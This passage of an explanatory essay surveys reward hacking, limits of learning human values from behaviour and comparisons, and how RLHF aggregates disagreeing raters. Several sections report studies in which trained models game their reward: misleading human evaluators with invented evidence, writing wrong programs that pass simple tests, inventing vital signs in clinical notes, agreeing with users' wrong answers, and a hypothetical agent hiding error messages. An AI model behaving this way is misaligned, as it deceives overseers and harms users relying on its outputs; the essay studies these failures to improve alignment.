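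The guarantees also require a number that developers may not be able to measure. Karwowski and colleagues need an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, and admit that if the bound is wrong, the result can be as bad as unrestricted optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues need the correlation between the two rewards, which developers would have to estimate from the true reward of a sample of the base policy's behaviour. A sample can easily miss rare but severe harms. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward exactly, except that one reply in a million does harm worth 1,000 standard deviations of the proxy. A sample of 100,000 replies has a 90 percent chance of containing no such reply, in which case the correlation would look perfect. The actual correlation is about 0.71, because those rare replies account for half the variance of the true reward.

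Developers could ask people to rate a sample of replies and treat the ratings as the true reward. The correlation would then measure how well the proxy predicts people's ratings, including their mistakes. For the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp the ball, a proxy trained on the evaluator's judgements could match them perfectly, and a penalty based on that correlation would be far too weak.

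## Can a model learn the right reward from human behaviour and judgements?

Most of the guarantees for limited optimisation depend on knowing something about the true reward, such as how well the proxy correlates with it. Only people can supply that knowledge. A system can observe what people do or ask them to judge what it has done. Either way, it has to infer their values, which requires a theory of how those values lead to their actions and judgements.

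### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, usually a person's, and looks for the reward function behind it. The method needs a behavioural model, a rule that gives the policy a person would follow for each reward function she might have. One common rule assumes that she always takes the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that she takes better actions more often:

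$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{kA(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{kA(s,a')}}$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is zero for the best action and negative for the others, with worse actions getting lower values once later consequences are counted. The number $k$ sets how reliably she avoids worse actions. If she chooses tea over coffee 88 percent of the time, $k$ times the difference in reward must be about 2. Her behaviour fits a difference of 2 with $k = 1$ and a difference of 1 with $k = 2$ equally well. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the system only has to rank policies, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

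Potential shaping is harmless too. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the halfway point of a walk home has a potential of 10, while the start and home have 0. Reaching the halfway point adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel. Every potential except the first cancels in this way, so all policies gain or lose the same amount. The points for hitting targets in CoastRunners did change the best policy, because the boat lost nothing when it circled back for more.

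*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward would go undetected with each kind of data. If a system knows $k$ and has unlimited data on a Boltzmann-rational person, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where it observed her, but it may be harmful elsewhere. Suppose she can stay at home, which is worth 4 to her, or go to a beach where it is sunny half the time. Her choices show that the trip is worth 5 on average. That fits a reward of 10 for sun and 0 for rain, and it fits the reverse equally well. At a beach where it is sunny nine days in ten, the trip is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so she should go if the first is right and stay at home if the second is.

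The choices of a person who always takes the best action don't reveal how she ranks the other options. If she always picks tea over coffee and juice, her rewards for tea, coffee and juice could be 3, 2 and 0, or 3, 0 and 2. The difference doesn't matter for a system that always brings her tea, but it does matter if training stops short of the best policy, because the system may then bring her coffee or juice.

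### One choice explained three ways

So far the system has known how the person chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when the system has to learn this too. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

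Suppose a diner always chooses cake over fruit. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Fruit |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards | Either |

Watching her in more restaurants doesn't help, because the same three constructions work for any policy. Any reward function can explain a policy if we assume a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Asking her what she wants doesn't solve the problem either, at least in theory, because her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person who wanted fruit would say she wanted cake.

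Regret is the true return lost by following a policy instead of the best available one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour. For example, if rewards range from −1 to 1, a helper choosing once between cake and fruit can lose at most 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better in the worst case.

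The same ambiguity arises in cases more realistic than the anti-rational diner. A man who smokes every morning may enjoy it, or he may want to stop and keep failing. A helper should buy him cigarettes in the first case and perhaps hide them in the second.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They argue that preferring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour doesn't favour the true one.

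Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the diner would ever do takes a million bits. Any explanation that fits also reproduces her behaviour when its planner is run on its reward function, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. A programmer can turn the shortest program into any of the three explanations in the table by adding a few lines. For the rational one, the extra lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the diner does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the highest reward. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

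The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also record which of her actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this bias and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that judgements about rationality contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

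They admit that this last step is a conjecture supported by mostly qualitative arguments. But even if the true explanation were as short as any other, an opposite explanation would be nearly as short. It reverses every reward and has the planner aim for the lowest one, which takes only two minus signs and leaves the behaviour the same. The argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language that gave the true explanation a one-character name, but they would already need to know that explanation, so the assumption seems fair.

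### Tolerable and intolerable errors

In practice, researchers choose a behavioural model and accept that it is partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong the model can be before the learned reward becomes unreliable. The table gives the paper's results for a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality.

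| Error in the assumptions | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong value of $k$ | Still ranks all policies correctly |
| Wrong action probabilities, though the best actions remain the likeliest | Still has the right best policies, but may misrank others |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | May be badly wrong |
| Slightly wrong model of the environment | May be badly wrong |
| Slightly wrong record of the person's policy | May be badly wrong if she is almost indifferent |

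The assumption that people always choose the best action tolerates no errors at all.

A slight error can do so much damage because ambiguities that cancel exactly under the assumed conditions no longer cancel under the real ones, and nothing in the behaviour limits their size. In the beach example, a reward of 1,005 for sun and −995 for rain also averages 5 when the chance of sun is 50 percent. If the real chance is 51 percent, the trip is worth 25 under that reward but still about 5 to the woman. Potential shaping has the same weakness. If a system learns a reward with a discount factor of 0.91 when the right one is 0.90, a state with a potential of 1,000 gains a spurious reward of 10 each time the system reaches it.

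These are worst cases, and a learning algorithm that prefers moderate rewards would be unlikely to choose −995 for a rainy day. Skalse and Abate also consider learners that favour some reward functions over others, and report that their analysis stays largely the same. Their result about slight errors in the observed policy seems less worrying, because it relies on people who barely care which option they get and would therefore lose little, by their own standards, if the system got it wrong.

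Errors in the discount factor matter more because the standard behavioural models get discounting wrong. In these models, a day's delay always reduces value by the same proportion. But someone may choose 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow and also choose 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 in 30. No constant discount factor fits both choices. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though no theorem guarantees the result.

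### What comparisons reveal

The Bradley-Terry formula in RLHF is also a behavioural model. It is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two replies, with $k = 1$. If people chose this way and developers had unlimited comparisons, developers could work out the reward up to an added constant for each prompt. The constant is harmless because the language model has no control over its prompts.

Learning a reward from comparisons works only because people make mistakes. If they always picked the better reply, comparisons would rank three replies but not show whether the middle one was nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. The comparisons would then not settle whether a system should give the middle reply or toss a coin between the other two. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the more often people pick the worse of two replies, the closer the two are in quality.

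Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that how frequently people choose one reply over another often has little to do with how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If 99 percent choose the better reply in each case, the formula gives both improvements a value of $\log 99$, or about 4.6. Suppose a change to the model fixes the spelling in three replies but makes the medical advice dangerous in two others. The proxy reward rises by about 4.6. If bad medical advice is 100 times as harmful as a misspelling, the true reward falls by the equivalent of 197 misspellings.

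An error in $k$ is harmless only if it is the same for every prompt, and here it differs by a factor of 100 between kinds of prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always pick the best available model if it learns only which reply people prefer. Most datasets also include each pair of replies only once, so developers can't observe how often people would choose each reply. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model directly on comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss ended higher on 27 percent of the examples. Training therefore trades higher loss on some prompts for lower loss on others, although this doesn't show that the trades were bad.

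Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and said it took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the better reply. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is some evidence that the amounts contain information that choices don't, but a model trained on amounts would be expected to predict them better. The labellers also didn't have to spend any money.

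Some patterns of choice can't be represented by giving each option a score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that different people may want different things.

### Low average error and high regret

Even if people's judgements are sound and the behavioural model is right, developers have only a sample of judgements, and they usually check a reward model by its average error on similar data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a low average error guarantees low regret once a system optimises the learned reward.

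Fluri and colleagues proved that optimising a learned reward model is guaranteed to produce a good policy if the model's average error is low enough and the data cover every possible situation and action. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic data distributions for which the guarantee fails. It fails when some bad policy keeps to situations and actions that make up only a tiny share of the data, because a reward model can overrate that share and still have a low average error. They also show that similar problems remain when developers penalise departures from a base policy.

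Suppose a base model answers a question honestly 999 times in 1,000 and invents an answer once. The true reward is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for an invented one. The reward model correctly gives honest answers 1 but gives invented ones 3, so its average error on the base model's answers is only 0.003. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy's probability for each answer is the base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

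| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of invented answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

With a weak penalty, the regret is almost 1, the largest possible here. An average error below 0.001 would have guaranteed that honest answers still ranked first. But if the base model invented answers only once in a billion attempts, the average error would have to be below one in a billion for the same guarantee.

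*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a general limit on this effect. The gap between the average proxy and true rewards is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data, multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the trained policy's chi-squared divergence from that data. In the example, this error is about 0.095, and the multiplier for a policy that always invents answers is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6. Their product is 3, exactly the gap in the last row.

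In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure in a language model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness. Its scoring rules rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes that invented them. Only 1.6 percent of the base model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had another AI model revise the scoring rules using eight of the base model's notes, each scored by a stronger model that stood in for a physician. After training against the revised judge, 19.8 percent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, and the stronger model's average score for the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

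### When the evaluators are wrong

More labels would correct the reward model in these examples if they included the rare outputs. But if people also mistake invented answers for good ones, more labels would reinforce the error.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes this more likely. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to decide whether the results were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but the share that were correct hardly changed. With one reward model, people accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent after.

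The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

These models had only 7 billion parameters, so we can infer little about current systems from the figures. The time limits also made the evaluators' job harder. But one of the reward models had learned from people with no time limit, and the model trained on it still became better at persuading people who had a time limit.

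Evaluators can also make mistakes because they see only part of what happened. Suppose an agent installs software successfully 60 percent of the time, and an error message appears whenever it fails. An evaluator who sees only the screen can safely approve every attempt without a message. But if training on her approval teaches the agent to hide the messages, her rule becomes wrong, and she will approve every attempt although 40 percent still fail. She needs to see the full record, rather than have more time or more examples.

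Developers now often replace human evaluators with AI judges. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that these judges tend to favour long replies and their own writing, and that some have rewarded replies made up only of punctuation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make an AI evaluator answer "Yes" to questions about incorrect solutions. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, while its reward kept rising.

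### Adding assumptions and evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope of learning values. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building them into the system. For example, assuming that people usually choose better options over worse ones rules out the anti-rational diner, and assuming that their choices depend on their wants rules out the indifferent one.

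This answers the objection that behaviour can't separate wants from errors, but only as far as the assumptions are right, and behaviour alone can't confirm them. The assumptions are also easier to dispute in realistic cases. To decide whether the smoker wants to quit, a system might give more weight to what he says when calm than to what he does when he craves a cigarette. That is reasonable, but it is partly a judgement about which of his wishes should count. A system could instead learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this by learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but met significant practical difficulties.

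Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either alone, provided that each reveals something the other doesn't. Most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so observing people in several environments may help more. If the woman values a trip at 5 where it is sunny half the time and at 9 where it is sunny nine days in ten, only rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for rain fit both. Asking people what they would pay also adds information about how much something matters to them, which their choices don't provide. But extra evidence doesn't correct a mistake that all the sources share, and the anti-rational explanation fits people's behaviour in every environment.

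### Labelling what training will produce

Rare errors are easier to address, because developers can collect judgements on the outputs that optimisation favours. They can also reuse old comparisons without collecting new judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons of replies that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved results in summarisation and chat, but it can't help if the old data contain no examples of the problem.

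Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose which outputs to label by sampling from a model already optimised against the flawed judge, keeping uncommon outputs more often than common ones. In the clinical experiment, they again used only eight labelled notes to revise the scoring rules. This time, training reduced the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, and average quality rose slightly, from 0.651 to 0.658.

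In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time at first, and optimising against this judge raised its error rate to 37.7 percent. The rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels on the base model's own answers, but was 2.1 percent with 256 labels chosen by the new method.

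Where developers can afford reliable labels, these results are a good answer to Fluri and colleagues' objection. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the existing judge's, which developers usually can't check. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If physicians failed to notice the invented vital signs, labelling more of those notes would train the judge to accept them.

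Known answers can help when an evaluator makes mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse in accuracy. This is encouraging for mathematics, but many questions have no known answer. Using several reward models together reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The models would also share any mistakes in the judgements they learned from.

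### Learning enough for a limited use

A system may not need the right reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The tea drinker's assistant can serve her well without knowing how she ranks coffee and juice, as long as it never runs out of tea. Skalse and Abate also note that when a system uses inverse reinforcement learning only to imitate someone, the inferred reward need not match that person's real motives.

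This reply answers much of the objection from ambiguity, and some of the objection from wrong behavioural models, for narrow systems whose results people can check. A scheduling assistant could learn that a client avoids early meetings without learning whether she dislikes mornings or has to take her children to school. If she asked it to plan a holiday, the reason would matter, and the assistant would have to ask her or observe her in other situations. The reply is weaker for ambitious value learning, because a very capable system would act in many situations where nobody had observed what people choose.

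## Is there a single reward function that represents human values?

The theorems about reward hacking assume that some true reward function ranks policies as people would. If no such function exists, even perfect data would not help a system learn it. Critics doubt that it exists because some goals can't be expressed as a reward on states and actions, a person's values may leave some choices open, and different people value different things.

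### Goals that no reward can express

A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called Markovian. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that a designer cannot convey every task with such a reward. This holds whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events.

The following case has the same structure as one of their examples. A delivery robot passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. People don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it keeps to the same side in both. Let the rewards for left and right be $a$ and $b$ in the first corridor, and $c$ and $d$ in the second.

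| First corridor | Second corridor | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | $a + c$ |
| Right | Right | Yes | $b + d$ |
| Left | Right | No | $a + d$ |
| Right | Left | No | $b + c$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a+b+c+d$, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ works.

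As with the circling boat, the designer can fix this by recording earlier choices in the state. A language model's state already includes its earlier text, so a reward can depend on whether the model kept a promise it made ten paragraphs ago. The objection is therefore much weaker for a chatbot than for the robot, though it still applies to commitments that extend beyond the recorded text. Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments and found that nearly every setting included some tasks that rewards could not express. But these tasks were random sets of policies, which are unlikely to resemble human goals, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

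Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a goal combines several rewards, such as the interests of several people, one reward function can reproduce the goal's ranking of policies only if the goal is a weighted sum of those rewards. A longer memory doesn't always remove this limit. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, each wants their own room cleaned, and their robot has time for one room a day. They agree that the robot should do as well as possible by whoever gets less. Always cleaning Ana's room gives her 1 and Ben 0, always cleaning Ben's gives her 0 and Ben 1, and tossing a coin gives each of them 0.5 on average. They therefore prefer the coin toss to both of the other policies. But under any reward function, the return from the coin toss is the average of the other two returns, so it can't be higher than both.

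Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any deterministic policy, some reward function makes it optimal. That could be enough if only the best policy mattered, but they focus on the whole ranking of policies because training rarely finds the best one.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues compares two reward functions, so it does not cover goals like Ana and Ben's. A similar argument works if small changes to a policy make only small differences to how good people think it is. If two policies have the same proxy return but people prefer one, a slight change to the other can raise its proxy return while people still like it less. The proxy then ranks the worse policy higher. A proxy can avoid this only if people are indifferent between all policies with the same proxy return. No non-trivial reward function meets that condition for Ana and Ben's goal, so every non-trivial proxy for it is hackable.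 Unlike an ordinary true reward, their goal has no exact proxy to aim for.

### Values that leave some choices open

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) says the traditional test for such cases is to improve one option slightly. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra 100 dollars in either country should decide the matter. If it doesn't, no reward function can describe her attitude, because it would have to give both options the same number, and adding anything to one would make that option better.

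Some philosophers reply that one option really is better and she just doesn't know which. The true reward would then exist, but she couldn't tell a system what it is, so this reply offers little practical help.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not settled on a standard. They criticise research on value alignment for assuming that a precise description of people's values already exists or can be discovered. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they are not equal. An earlier paper, also called *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), cites Chang's view that a person facing such options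 can create a new reason for one by committing to it. If so, observing the would-be emigrant before she commits can't reveal which option is right for her, because the reason that would settle it doesn't exist yet. Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups with unequal power. They want developers to treat dissent as evidence that a system's specification needs changing, rather than as noise.

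Incomplete values do undermine Theorem 1. Suppose the woman cares about freedom and security, and counts a change as worse only if it lowers one and doesn't raise the other. Any weighted sum of the two with positive weights is then unhackable, because a change that is worse by her standard always lowers the sum. There are infinitely many such proxies that aren't equivalent. But unhackability is too weak a test to protect her, because a proxy that counts only freedom also passes. A system optimizing that proxy could eliminate her security for a tiny gain in freedom, and the result wouldn't be worse by her standard.

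Tan and colleagues suggest that developers use vector-valued rewards, which keep a separate number for each kind of value and so can show people where they face a hard choice. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or health, so a record of what someone preferred doesn't explain why they preferred it or what they would want in a new situation. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less.

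Tan and colleagues therefore propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A general assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences. They still accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other.

Roles are an attractive basis for alignment because people can often agree on what a good doctor or librarian does while disagreeing about how to live. A role's norms also don't have to change whenever a user changes her mind, and they give developers a narrower target that is easier to discuss. But a developer who trains a system to follow these norms still has to score how well it does so. A score for "being a good assistant" is a proxy, and the system can exploit its errors.

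### How RLHF combines people who disagree

Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He reasons that even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else, and that imposing it on them through a powerful technology could become a form of domination. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is one possible source of such principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers use it.

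Developers who use RLHF implicitly apply a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a reply to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on getting into college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

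Here is a version with numbers. Three groups of raters compare replies about essays, interviews and grants.

| Group | Share of raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 55% | Essays | Interviews | Grants |
| Middle income | 25% | Interviews | Grants | Essays |
| Low income | 20% | Grants | Interviews | Essays |

For each reply, the next table gives the share of raters who prefer it to the others, its Borda count, and its Bradley-Terry score, with the grants reply set at 0.

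| Reply | Against essays | Against interviews | Against grants | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Interviews | 45% | | 80% | 62.5% | 0.84 |
| Grants | 45% | 20% | | 32.5% | 0 |

The interviews reply gets the highest score, although 55 percent of raters prefer the essays reply to it. The reward model would predict that 55 percent prefer the interviews reply.

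Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the general result. If developers have unlimited data and the model can give each reply any score, training ends when

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

for every reply $y$, where $z$ is a reply drawn from the same pool. In other words, each reply's predicted average success matches its actual average success. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

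The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose each rater gains 3, 2 and 1 from their first, second and third choices, except that low-income students gain 20 from the grants reply because they learn from it how to afford college. The average gain is then 5.05 for grants, 2.25 for interviews and 2.10 for essays, so the reply with the lowest Borda score helps people the most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Whitfill and Slocum: no method can always recover the ranking by average gain from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

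The result also depends on which replies are in the data. Without the grants reply, essays would beat interviews by 55 to 45. With three paraphrases of the grants reply instead of one, the count for interviews would rise to 71 percent while essays stayed at 55. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common when a language model writes the candidate replies. Giving less weight to replies that resemble many others makes the scores more stable, but somebody then has to decide which replies count as similar.

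Raters can also gain by lying. If 25 of the 55 percent in the high-income group claimed to like interviews least, the count would fall to 50 percent for interviews and rise to 45 for grants, so essays, the group's favourite, would win with 55.

Other methods expose the disagreement or resolve it differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of cases. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell only from 68 to 66 percent. They did not test chatbots trained on these reward models, but the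 result suggests that a single average score had hidden a conflict developers would want to know about.

Instead of using a single score, Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest rival. In the college example it would choose the essays reply, which a majority prefers to each of the others. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it randomises among the three. Halpern and colleagues also report limits on how much average welfare such methods can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Boltzmann rule with a large reliability $\eta$. With one comparison per person, any method can fall short of the best possible average by a factor of about $\eta/2$ in the worst case. Nash learning does no worse than this, while standard RLHF without a KL penalty can do about twice as badly or worse.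 The factor grows with reliability because only people's mistakes reveal the size of a difference, and more reliable people make fewer of them.

A different voting rule can therefore reduce the loss, but it doesn't reveal what everyone wants. In this example, Nash learning doesn't help the low-income students, who rank the essays reply last.

### Why no proxy is safe for two people who disagree

Suppose non-trivial reward functions represent two people's values, and the two people rank policies differently. Theorem 1 then implies that no non-trivial proxy can be unhackable for both of them over any set of policies that contains an open set, because the proxy would have to rank policies exactly as each of them does. Skalse and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

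For example, suppose Ana values a clean attic at 2 and a clean bedroom at 1, while Ben values a clean attic at 1 and a clean bedroom at 2. A natural compromise is a proxy that gives 1 for each clean room.

| Change in what the robot cleans | Proxy return | Ana's return | Ben's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic on 60% of days → bedroom on 90% | 0.6 → 0.9 | 1.2 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 1.8 |
| Bedroom on 60% of days → attic on 90% | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.9 |

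Both changes raise the proxy return, but the first makes Ana worse off and the second makes Ben worse off. Adjusting the weights can't protect them both. This result doesn't extend to finite sets of policies. For example, if the robot can only clean each room always or never, the same proxy doesn't reverse either person's ranking of the policies.

This applies to nearly any two people, since even a slight difference in how they weigh two things is enough. But if the robot has time for both rooms, training on the compromise still leads it to clean both every day, which is the best result for each person. The theorem rules out a guarantee that no increase in the score will ever make anyone worse off, a guarantee that few laws or budgets could meet either.

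A weaker requirement is that no increase in the score should make everyone worse off. Any sum of people's rewards with positive weights meets it, but a learned reward may not. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model can rank one reply above another even though every rater prefers the second. The proof concerns models that score replies by a weighted sum of fixed features. Because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. This can happen even with complete data on every rater's preferences.

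### Whether a shared minimum would be enough

If no reward function represents human values, developers can't follow the advice to put broad human values into the reward. But the warning about optimising a narrow reward still applies, and it becomes stronger for goals like Ana and Ben's.

One reply is that the true reward need only represent a minimum that nearly everyone accepts. Gabriel calls a similar aim minimalist alignment, which means tying AI to some plausible scheme of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, without looking for the best scheme. He suggests human rights as a possible basis, since different traditions support them for different reasons. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) add that a global consensus would have real value only if it came from deep and inclusive discussion.

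The discussion about which values AI should follow is unfinished. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found agreement on principles such as fairness, privacy and avoiding harm, but differences in what those principles meant. People from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing the guidelines.

Suppose people agreed on a moral minimum, and a reward function could represent it by subtracting points for grave harms. Everyone would then share one true reward, so the problem of pleasing two people at once would disappear. But the reward for an ordinary task would still not be equivalent to that shared reward, so by Theorem 1 it would still be hackable. A system trained only to respect the minimum could do so by doing nothing.

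Combining the task and the shared minimum in a weighted sum lets a system trade one for the other. If it earns 1 point for each job and loses 1,000 for each grave harm, causing a harm is worthwhile whenever it makes 1,001 more jobs possible. A better approach is to maximise the number of jobs while keeping the rate of harm below a limit. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can rank policies this way, except in special cases such as when every policy already meets the limit. Specialised algorithms can still pursue such a goal, so developers can use a shared minimum as a constraint on the reward rather than as the reward itself.

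Language models normally give every possible text some probability, so a constraint that set the limit at exactly zero would rule out all of them. Someone has to choose a higher limit, and people who agree that a harm is grave may disagree about how much risk of it to accept. The developer also needs a way to detect the harm. If the detector catches leaked names but misses leaked medical details, a system can start leaking medical details instead of names and appear to have improved. The best argument for this approach is that a short list of grave harms should still be easier to check than everything people value.

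A minimum also leaves most choices open. Gabriel observes that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods such as education give more guidance but have less support. None of the three replies about college violates anyone's right not to be harmed, so a minimum based on such rights can't help the chatbot choose among them. A right to education might support the reply about grants, but fewer people would accept that right as part of the minimum.

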